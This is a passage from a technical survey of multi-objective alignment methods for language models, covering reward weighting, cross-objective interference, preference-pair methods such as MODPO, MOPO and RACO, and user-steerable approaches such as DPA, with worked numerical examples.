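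Some of GDPO's advantage depends on the weight of the conditional length reward. When Liu and colleagues lowered it to 0.25, GRPO's average accuracy rose to 70.6%, about the same as GDPO's 70.4% at full weight. But 20.2% of GRPO's answers then exceeded the length limit, compared with 4.9% of GDPO's. Lowering the weight also affected length more predictably than before, at least with GRPO, whose share of AIME answers over the limit rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2%. With GDPO, that share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75 and then barely changed.

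The team also trained the 7B model to write code, with rewards for passing tests, staying within the limit when the program passes, and running without errors. Adding the third reward to GDPO reduced errors on all four benchmarks (from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests), but also lowered the pass rate on all four by 0.2 to 3.3 points. With all three rewards, GDPO and GRPO had similar pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and exceeded the limit less often.

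For the Suez question, a conditional reward would give credit for concision only if the answer has the right date. Requiring only that the answer contain no false claims would not be enough, because "I don't know" would then get the full reward for concision.

The bonus for brevity also changes when the policy should abstain. Under the earlier rule of $+1$ for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-1$ for a wrong one, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability $p$ of being correct is above 50%. If a short correct answer earns an extra point, the expected reward for a short answer becomes $2p - (1-p)$, which is positive above 33%, so the policy has more incentive to guess. A team that adds a bonus of $b$ can keep the same threshold by raising the penalty for a wrong answer from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1+b)$, which is 2 in this case.

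### When a rising total lowers one objective

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call it *cross-objective interference* when training on a combined score improves some objectives while others get worse. They derive a condition for it from the exact solution in the first section, in which the best policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Let $s$ be the combined score and $\eta$ a small step size. One step of training changes the policy $\pi$ to

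$$\pi^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta s(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\eta s(x,y')}\big]} \approx \pi(y \mid x)\,\big(1 + \eta\,(s(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[s])\big)$$

The approximation uses $e^z \approx 1 + z$ for small $z$. It means that responses with above-average scores become more likely. To find the effect on objective $m$, we multiply by its reward $r_m$ and add up over all responses:

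$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_m s] - \mathbb{E}[r_m]\,\mathbb{E}[s]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

So an objective improves when responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on it, and gets worse when they tend to score badly. Across many prompts, the change depends on the average covariance between the two scores within each prompt. Lu and Jiang show that the rule still holds for methods like GRPO, which limit the size of each update, as long as the limit removes only a small part of the update.

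For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_k)$$

Suppose a policy's accuracy scores have a variance of 0.04, and their covariance with concision is −0.06 because its more accurate answers tend to be longer. With a weight of 1 on each, accuracy's covariance with the total reward is $0.04 - 0.06 = -0.02$, so a small training step makes the policy less accurate. Halving the weight on concision changes this covariance to $0.04 - 0.03 = +0.01$, so accuracy improves.

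Concision can also still improve. If its variance is 0.16, its covariance with the total is $0.16 - 0.06 = 0.10$ at equal weights and $0.08 - 0.06 = 0.02$ at half weight. Any weight on concision between 0.375 and about 0.67 improves both objectives. A team can estimate these covariances from the rollouts it already has, but it has to keep updating them because they change with the policy.

### Nine algorithms on the same problems

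Lu and Jiang then tested how common interference is by comparing nine algorithms on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Five of the algorithms combine the rewards: the plain weighted sum, a Lagrangian method, a smoothed Tchebycheff rule, and two methods covered in the next part, dynamic reward weighting and PAMA. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) combine the gradients of the separate objectives. An objective's gradient is the direction in which the network's parameters should move to improve it.

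They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the usual noise, while another objective improved. They tested the nine algorithms and their own method on three small models, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. Of the 19 runs, 18 used a Qwen2.5 model, and the other used the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. The pattern was much the same with GRPO, where 21 of 30 runs showed interference.

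Larger models also differed. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80. Weights tuned on one model may therefore not suit another.

To check that the combination of objectives was responsible, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Average tokens |
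|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on all three rewards still made the model much more accurate than it was at the start, but less accurate than training on accuracy alone. The row for conciseness suggests why. A response earned that reward if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far. That average fell as responses got shorter, so the model had to keep shortening its responses to earn the reward, and the model trained on conciseness alone ended up writing two tokens. A fixed limit, like the one in the GDPO experiments, doesn't reward further shortening once responses meet it. So some of the interference in this study probably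 comes from using a length reward whose target kept falling.

Response length may also account for part of the difference between models. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B's answers were about 650 tokens long, while those of the other large models had shrunk to about 100. This doesn't explain why Qwen3's answers stopped at that length. Lu and Jiang theorize that training can stall at a poor compromise when the model gives little probability to the best response, or when the updates from different tokens cancel. They call this mainly an explanatory framework, because the quantities involved require too much computation for modern models.

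The covariance law was only a partly reliable warning sign. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the objective called helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts, and helpfulness did fall. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak even though almost no covariances were negative. In a safety experiment, helpfulness had a slightly negative average covariance and still rose from 0.39 to 0.72. Lu and Jiang point out that the law covers only one small step. It also treats each prompt separately, but an update that shortens answers to easy questions can also shorten answers to hard ones, because the same network produces both.

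### Raising the weight of a struggling objective

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, turns the law into a rule for changing weights during training. For each objective, it keeps a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between the objective's reward and the training signal each response receives. If the average is below a target $c_m^*$, the objective's weight goes up:

$$\log w_m \leftarrow \log w_m + \eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m)$$

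When every objective is above its target, the weights do not change. The table shows how the accuracy target affected Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

| Accuracy target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain weighted sum) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
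| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, and responses became about 60% longer. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects accuracy but makes responses less concise, so it makes a different trade-off rather than improving every objective.

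The covariance had little to do with the gain. It normally ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, and targets within that range didn't help. With targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the rule raised accuracy's weight at every step. A preset schedule that did the same might work as well. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights equal to COVER's average weights. The model followed 71.4% of the instructions with COVER and 67.6% with the fixed weights, which is some evidence that the timing of the weight changes matters. But its helpfulness score was lower with COVER, 0.729 compared with 0.764.

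With COVER, the pass rate on a programming test also fell less, by 0.090 instead of 0.141, again with a loss of conciseness. COVER didn't help when an objective collapsed quickly. In a summarisation test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their coverage of the reference summary, with or without COVER. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 worked best, and the target of 0.40 that suited the smaller model made the early fall in accuracy worse on average. With GRPO, COVER did no better than the plain weighted sum on any of the three small models.

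### Dynamic reward weighting and PAMA

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, an earlier paper that Lu and Jiang also worked on, describes two ways of adapting rewards during training. The first keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the combined reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the model extends the Pareto front found so far. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor applied to every rollout, so any benefit with GRPO must come from something else, such as a KL penalty inside the reward.

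The second method changes the balance between objectives. With $\nabla J_i$ as the gradient of objective $i$, it updates each weight by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\,\Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle\Big)$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast the weights change. An objective gains weight when it still has a large gradient and when improving it also helps the others. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, conciseness quickly fell to about 20% of the weight, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the best fixed weighting on accuracy, at 0.836, and its responses averaged 650 tokens compared with 831 to 861. These figures average over all the versions of the model on each front, so they don't describe one finished model.

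The later comparison, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, was less favourable to dynamic weighting, which ended with an accuracy of 0.361, against 0.359 for the plain weighted sum. The earlier success may be partly due to the use of Qwen3, on which the objectives usually improve together anyway.

PAMA, the method in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, finds the weighted average of the advantages that is closest to zero, which avoids computing a gradient for each objective. If the advantages are all positive, this average equals the smallest advantage, and if their signs differ, it is zero. PAMA also replaces negative advantages with zero, so the policy learns only from responses that score better than expected on every objective. For example, a response with advantages of 0.5 for helpfulness and 2 for truthfulness gets a combined advantage of 0.5 and becomes more likely, while one with $+1$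 and $-1$ has no effect on training.

This method takes little computation and updates the model cautiously. The paper proves that PAMA reaches a point where no small change improves every objective, although such a point can be far from the best trade-off. PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum and a gradient-based method on models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 7B, but in each of these experiments one of the two rewards favoured longer responses. In Lu and Jiang's tests, which rewarded shorter responses, PAMA failed to learn the maths task, probably because few responses were better than expected on accuracy, clarity and conciseness at once, so it had little to learn from.

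### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Most of the evidence in this section comes from maths and code, where a program can check the answer. The tests on open-ended text often use crude rewards. PAMA's experiment with LLaMA-2 used dialogue prompts, but it trained the model to give harmless answers that were as long as possible. In Lu and Jiang's IFEval and safety experiments, "helpfulness" is a word count, capped at 150 words in one and 120 in the other. A fall in that score means answers got shorter, whether or not they became less useful.

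Image captioning is a closer comparison, although it isn't chat. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe pictures and used language models to judge the results. One reward measures the share of a caption's claims that are correct and refer to something visible, another measures how much of a reference caption it covers, and a third measures how well it reads. A policy can raise the first by writing less and the second by writing more. Ye and colleagues therefore give the third reward only if the caption's length is within a set range around the reference's. They normalise the rewards separately, as in GDPO, and report better results than with ordinary GRPO.

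Their method improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all three main tests. Its score rose from 46.0 to 53.4 for correct and complete captions, from 74.9 to 79.1 for answering questions from captions, and from 13.7 to 28.5 in head-to-head comparisons. Average caption length also increased, from 136 to 192. By contrast, an earlier 3-billion-parameter model, trained to write captions useful for answering questions, gained 12.6 points on the question test but lost 16.6 in the comparisons, and its captions became three times as long.

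Like the rescaling discussed earlier, GDPO can magnify a reward model's errors, because it rescales scores within each prompt. It gives truthfulness scores of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 the same advantages (−1, 0 and +1) as scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A minimum value for $\sigma_k$ would prevent this.

Conditional rewards also depend on the quality of the check. In maths, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. In chat, the check would usually be whether a truthfulness score exceeds a threshold, and a convincing false answer that passes would also be rewarded for brevity.

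## Training directly on preference pairs

Reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training and scores each one on every objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both steps and trains the policy on a fixed set of labeled pairs.

### The DPO loss

As in the derivation of the length-regularised loss, a policy implies a reward for each response, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt:

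$$u_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A response has a positive implied reward if the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does. The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with these implied rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(u_\pi(x,y_w) - u_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Every implied reward starts at zero, so every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss by making winners more likely relative to losers.

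### What one winner per pair hides

A team with separate ratings could add them up for each response and call the one with the higher total the winner. The table shows four pairs with invented ratings, helpfulness first and then truthfulness. The third pair is responses A and B from the Suez example.

| Response 1 | Response 2 | Winner by total | More helpful | More truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
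| (4, 4) | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2) | (1, 4) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | (3, 4) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 1) | (1, 4) | tie | 1 | 2 |

The first two pairs get the same label, although in one pair response 1 is better in every way and in the other it is less truthful. The fourth pair usually drops out of the data as a tie, even though its ratings differ the most.

Keeping a separate set of pairs for each objective preserves these differences. The simplest way to use them is to train on a weighted sum of the DPO losses, but this averages the raters' probabilities instead of the rewards. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's on helpfulness and 3 lower on truthfulness. Raters then choose A 73% of the time for helpfulness and 5% for truthfulness. With equal weights, the combined loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability of choosing A is 39%. This corresponds to a reward gap of −0.45,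 whereas averaging the rewards would give −1. Weighted losses understate the large difference in truthfulness because a probability can't fall below zero.

### MODPO: one set of pairs and a margin

Zhou and colleagues derived multi-objective DPO (MODPO) to match the solution that reinforcement learning aims for with a weighted sum of rewards. For the best policy under weights $w$, the exact solution gives

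$$\sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y) = u_\pi(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Suppose the team has preference pairs for objective $k$ and reward models for the others. Solving for $r_k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(u_\pi(x,y) - \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\, r_j(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\Big)$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss for objective $k$ cancels $Z(x)$ again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[u_\pi(x,y_w) - u_\pi(x,y_l) - \sum_{j\ne k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

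This is the DPO loss with a margin computed from the other rewards and a scaling factor of $1/w_k$. Length-regularised DPO has the same form, with a per-token penalty as the other reward.

Suppose the pairs are about helpfulness, a truthfulness model scores A 3 points below B, and both weights are 0.5. Let $\Delta$ be A's implied reward minus B's. When a rater chose A, the loss is $-\log\sigma(2\Delta + 3)$, which is small at $\Delta = 0$, so the policy learns little from that choice. When a rater chose B, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-2\Delta - 3)$, which is large at $\Delta = 0$ and pushes the policy towards B. If 73% of raters chose A, the average loss is lowest when $2\Delta + 3 = 1$, or $\Delta = -1$. This equals the weighted sum of the helpfulness gap of 1 and the truthfulness gap of −3, $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-3)$, so the policy learns to favour B even though most raters chose A as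 more helpful.

The balance depends on the minority who chose B. Most datasets have a single label per pair, and if that label marks A as the winner, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ rises. The policy then has to learn the strength of the preference from similar pairs, or training has to stop before $\Delta$ grows too large.

MODPO can also work without preference pairs. Zhou and colleagues suggest labeling response pairs at random, which adds an objective that favors neither response. The loss is then lowest when the policy's implied reward gap between the two responses equals the weighted gap from the reward models. A team with HelpSteer-style ratings could train reward models on them and use this version.

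### MODPO's results and costs

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF on two tasks. The first used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two existing reward models both supplied the labels and scored the results, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as RLHF's. MODPO did better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn to refuse during reinforcement learning. MODPO also beat the weighted sum of DPO losses.

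The second task used the question-answering data from Fine-Grained RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Each experiment balanced overall preference against one other quality: relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO beat RLHF at a similar distance from the reference model, most clearly for relevance and factuality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the simple +1 and −1 scores for these two qualities made the reinforcement learning updates noisier.

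Zhou and colleagues used the same reward models to train and evaluate the policies, as in the original Fine-Grained RLHF study. When factuality had a high weight, some policies avoided errors by copying passages from the source. Copying also made answers more complete, so they replaced completeness with overall preference in one of their three-objective tests. MODPO beat RLHF in that test too.

The saving in computation is clearer. On BeaverTails, training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On question answering, it took 9.4 and 34.0, so training four policies with different weights would take about 38 GPU hours with MODPO and 136 with RLHF. These figures exclude training the reward models, but a team can reuse the same ones for every set of weights.

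MODPO still requires training a new policy for each set of weights, and its reward scores need a common scale. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not combine as a weighted sum. They used no human judges, tested at most three objectives, and didn't test the method on multi-turn dialogue or mathematical reasoning.

### MOPO: a minimum instead of a weight

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, apply the ε-constraint method, with its minimums instead of weights, to preference pairs. Their version, MOPO, measures each objective by how often raters would prefer the policy's response to one from a comparison policy $\mu$:

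$$\max_\pi\; P_{\text{help}}(\pi \succ \mu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{truth}}(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b$$

Here $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Probabilities have a fixed scale, so a floor of 0.6 means winning 60% of comparisons on truthfulness. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the floor, the solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p_{\text{help}}(y \succ \mu) + \lambda\, p_{\text{truth}}(y \succ \mu)}{\tau}\Big)$$

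Suppose the reference and comparison policies both choose among the four Suez answers at random, and ties count as half a win. A and C each win 75% of comparisons on helpfulness. On truthfulness, A wins 12.5% and the others win 62.5% each. With $\tau = 0.1$ and no floor, the best policy chooses A and C about 49% of the time each. A floor of 0.6 on the truthfulness win rate limits A to at most 5%. A multiplier of about 0.58 meets this floor and raises C's share to 93%.

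MOPO estimates these probabilities from a limited dataset, and an estimate that is too high could make a policy seem to meet the floor when it doesn't. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a deliberately low estimate. It then trains the policy to imitate the responses in the dataset, giving more weight to those that the solution favours.

The practical version also resets the floor during training to a fraction of what a recent policy achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, a policy at 0.60 gets a floor of 0.54, and if it drops to that level, the next floor is about 0.49. A team that wants a firm minimum for truthfulness should therefore keep the floor fixed.

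Agnihotri and colleagues support their approach with a toy problem in which DPO misses much of the Pareto front, whether it trains on one objective, on pairs where both objectives agree, or on labels from a blended reward. The blended reward's failure is weak evidence against weighted sums, because varying the weight could in principle reach the entire front in one version of the problem. In the other version, choosing randomly between the two extreme responses scores higher on average on both rewards than the constrained solution, just as the coin toss between X and Y beat Z.

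The language-model tests are more informative. Separate reward models scored the responses, and the table shows the normalised scores for Zephyr-7B. PARM, a rival method, uses a reward model to steer the policy's responses according to weights the user supplies.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Preferred summary | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, only pairs where both objectives agree | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
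| MODPO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| PARM | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| MOPO | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

MOPO did best on dialogue, but PARM was slightly ahead on summaries. Training only on pairs where the objectives agree did poorly on both tasks, which suggests that the conflicting pairs contain useful information.

Agnihotri and colleagues also used MOPO to keep response length within a chosen range while improving helpfulness. The mean length stayed within the range in every test, but individual responses could fall outside it.

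### RACO: correcting conflicting updates

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* introduces RACO, which needs no reward models. RACO computes a DPO loss and a gradient $g_i$ for each objective, then uses the developer's weights $w_i$ to combine the gradients into $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It then searches near $g_0$ for an update that helps the objective that would otherwise improve least. CAGrad, an existing method, also does this, but it can overcorrect in favour of an objective the developer considers minor. RACO limits each objective's share of the correction to that objective's weight.

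To see the effect in two dimensions, suppose the gradients are $(1, 0)$ for quality and $(-1, 1.7)$ for conciseness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The correction can be at most 0.4 times as long as $g_0$. The table gives each objective's improvement per unit of step size for a very small step.

| Update | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| CAGrad | 0.51 | 0.51 |
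| RACO | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The weighted sum makes conciseness slightly worse. CAGrad improves quality and conciseness equally, even though the developer gave quality four times the weight. RACO also improves both, but it improves quality more.

The paper proves that, under standard smoothness assumptions, RACO converges to points where no small change improves every objective. The gradient of the plain weighted loss is also zero at these points. In theory, then, RACO can't converge to any point that a weighted sum couldn't, so any advantage has to come from the path it takes or from where training stops.

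One experiment trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Human labels determined which summary won on quality, and the shorter one won on conciseness. Each objective was scored from 0 to 1 by how strongly the policy favoured the winner of each held-out pair. RACO often improved both scores where a weighted sum of losses improved one and harmed the other. In 60% of the dataset's pairs, the better summary was the longer one. The two scores on such a pair add up to 1, so any gain in quality is an equal loss in conciseness. Improving both overall therefore depends on the other 40%, where the shorter summary was also better.

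This measure also doesn't show what summaries the policy would write. A second experiment tested this by having two judge models score new summaries for quality and faithfulness to the source. RACO had better trade-offs on both policies, especially when one objective had most of the weight.

RACO's results on BeaverTails were mixed. GPT-5.1 compared its responses with those of two rival methods on four models, putting harmlessness first. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons. At lower weights, it won less than half in six of the settings, with a low of 43%. Judging by the percentages, each comparison probably used only 83 prompts. If so, a win rate must be about 61% to be clearly better than half.

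### MGDA-Decoupled: helping the objective with most left to learn

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) also combines gradients from separate DPO losses, but without requiring the developer to set weights. It builds on MGDA, which chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. The resulting update improves every objective whenever such an update exists. But MGDA gives a large weight to an objective with a small gradient, even if the model has almost nothing left to learn from it.

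Their method divides each gradient by its loss before choosing the weights:

$$\min_{c}\;\Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i}\Big\rVert \qquad \text{with } c_i \ge 0,\;\; \sum_i c_i = 1$$

It then applies these weights to the original gradients. A high loss with a small gradient suggests that an objective is far from its best value, so the method gives it more weight.

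Suppose helpfulness has a gradient of $(3, 0)$ and a loss of 0.6, while truthfulness has a gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and a loss of 0.1. MGDA gives helpfulness 21% of the weight, and the new method gives it 70%. The larger weight favors helpfulness, which has more room to improve, but the update makes truthfulness worse. When the losses differ, the new method does not keep MGDA's guarantee that every objective improves.

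Vári-Kakas and colleagues turned UltraFeedback's four ratings into separate preference pairs for each objective and used them to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Harmlessness is part of the paper's motivation, but it isn't one of the four ratings. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

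| Training | Gemma, helpful | Gemma, truthful | Qwen, helpful | Qwen, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 11.3 | −61.4 | −54.9 |
| DPO, one winner by total rating | 16.9 | 11.1 | −58.8 | −51.7 |
| Separate pairs, equal weights | 19.1 | 11.9 | −57.4 | −51.7 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 19.4 | 12.2 | −57.1 | −51.4 |

Keeping the objectives separate helped slightly in three of the four columns and made no difference in the fourth. MGDA-Decoupled scored only 0.3 points higher than equal weights in each column. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested for significant improvement over the starting models, so they don't establish that their method beats equal weights.

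Small differences are unsurprising here because UltraFeedback's qualities often agree and all four sets of pairs came from the same responses. The high KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$) also pulled every trained model towards the same reference model. Every DPO loss starts at 0.69, so dividing by the losses has little effect until they diverge. The language-model tests didn't include ordinary MGDA, so they don't show whether the division helped.

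### Mixing checkable and subjective objectives

A program can check some objectives, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, but others, such as an engaging explanation, need a judge. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) train on both kinds with MAH-DPO. The objectives share one network, but each has its own output layer and its own DPO loss. When generating a response, the model uses a weighted combination of the output layers' scores for each possible next word, so a developer can change how much each objective counts without retraining.

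They report improvements on several objectives at once in maths, human values and tutoring, with limited interference. Checkable objectives gained most from search during generation, in which a reward model selects among possible next steps, while subjective objectives gained more from the multi-objective training.

### When to train on fixed pairs

These methods suit a team with good labels and little computing power, since training needs less of it than reinforcement learning does. Settings are also easy to compare by repeating runs on the same data. If every objective has its own pairs, a weighted sum of DPO losses is a sensible baseline, because more complicated methods haven't consistently beaten it by much. MODPO makes more sense when a reward model or an automatic checker scores truthfulness. MOPO suits a team that finds it easier to set a minimum for an objective than a weight.

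The main weakness is that the policy's own responses are never evaluated during training. DPO compares only the two responses in each pair, so its loss can fall while other responses become more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response A and the preferred response B a probability of 0.2 each, and all other responses a total of 0.6. If training changes these to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89, the loss falls because B is now ten times as likely as A. But B is half as likely as before, and the probability that A and B lost has gone to responses that no one rated for this prompt.

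Some of those responses may contain errors that are absent from the data. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that DPO's answers grew much longer than the preferred ones in the data. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning scores such responses during training, although a poor truthfulness model may reward their errors.

A team can reduce this risk by sampling from the trained policy, labeling the new responses on each objective and training again. This takes more work than a single round but doesn't require a full reinforcement learning loop. If new errors appear in each round, or if a reliable checker can score responses cheaply, reinforcement learning is probably worth the extra computation.

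## Letting the user set the trade-off

Most of the methods so far produce a policy with one fixed balance, so a user who wants only a date and a user writing an essay would need different models. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 GPU hours to train 11 policies, varying the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness in steps of 0.1. Covering three objectives with the same step size would take 66 policies.

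A single system can instead read the user's preference from the prompt, merge the parameters of several trained models, or combine those models' predictions as it writes each word.

### SteerLM and unreachable targets

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on responses that already have ratings. It puts the ratings $\mathbf{r}$ into the prompt and trains the model to reproduce the response that earned them:

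$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,\mathbf{r})}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{r})\big]$$

After training, the user writes the ratings they want. The HelpSteer team used this method when they requested a 4 on every quality.

Some combinations of ratings are impossible to achieve. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. A few words can't summarise the play helpfully, so the training data contains nothing like the request and the model's response is unpredictable. The possible combinations also depend on the prompt, so a user would have to know which ones are possible for each prompt before choosing the ratings.

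### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang and colleagues' own method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), has the user give a direction instead of a target. The direction is a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and the reward is

$$R(x, \mathbf{v}, y) = \mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y) = \sum_k v_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

Among the responses a model can write, one always scores highest, so every direction has an answer. Fixing the length at 1 loses nothing, because doubling $\mathbf{v}$ doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Here are two invented responses scored on helpfulness and verbosity, in that order:

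| Response | Scores | $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$ | $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, -0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | (60, 70) | 60 | 48 − 42 = 6 |
| Shorter | (50, 30) | 50 | 40 − 18 = 22 |

The longer response scores 10 points higher on helpfulness and 40 points higher on verbosity. A user who cares only about helpfulness gets the longer response, but one who would give up more than a quarter of a point of helpfulness to avoid a point of verbosity gets the shorter one.

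Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with ten outputs on top of Mistral-7B to supply the scores. Five outputs predict HelpSteer's ratings and five predict UltraFeedback's, including an overall score, with all ratings rescaled to 0–100. The policy uses only two scores. Helpfulness is the average of UltraFeedback's four separate ratings, one of which is truthfulness, and verbosity comes from HelpSteer.

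They drew directions evenly from the arc between $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. They left out directions that reward verbosity because helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, and training for helpfulness alone already makes answers longer.

Training then used rejection sampling. For each prompt, they picked five directions, generated 16 responses for each direction and kept the one with the highest $\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{r}$. They fine-tuned the model to produce the kept response given the prompt, with the direction in the system prompt. In the first round, no model could follow directions, so they used a SteerLM model to generate 80 responses to each prompt for a range of ratings.

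They ran four rounds, each starting from the same supervised model. The rounds alternated between two halves of the prompts, so the model writing the responses had never trained on the prompts it was answering. About 15% of the fine-tuning data was original UltraFeedback responses, included to limit forgetting. Each round took about 60 GPU hours.

On 2,000 validation prompts, DPA's front dominated the results of SteerLM and of Zephyr-β, a model trained with DPO from the same supervised starting point. Each round of DPA training also improved on the one before. But DPA had an advantage because the scores came from the reward model that had selected its training responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with its own, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model's preferences differ from GPT-4-turbo's,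 so fitting one closely doesn't guarantee a high score from the other.

DPA has two weaknesses here. The first is that truthfulness is part of the helpfulness score, so a user who asks for brevity may unknowingly get less truthful responses. If a response loses 40 points on truthfulness and nothing on the other three ratings, its helpfulness falls by 10. With $\mathbf{v} = (0.8, -0.6)$, that lowers the combined reward by 8 points, while being 14 points less verbose raises it by 8.4. A separate truthfulness score with its own minimum would prevent this.

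The other weakness is that a negative weight on verbosity always rewards shorter responses, so the user can't ask for a medium length. Using the distance from a verbosity target as one of DPA's scores would solve this.

### Rewards-in-Context and MOC

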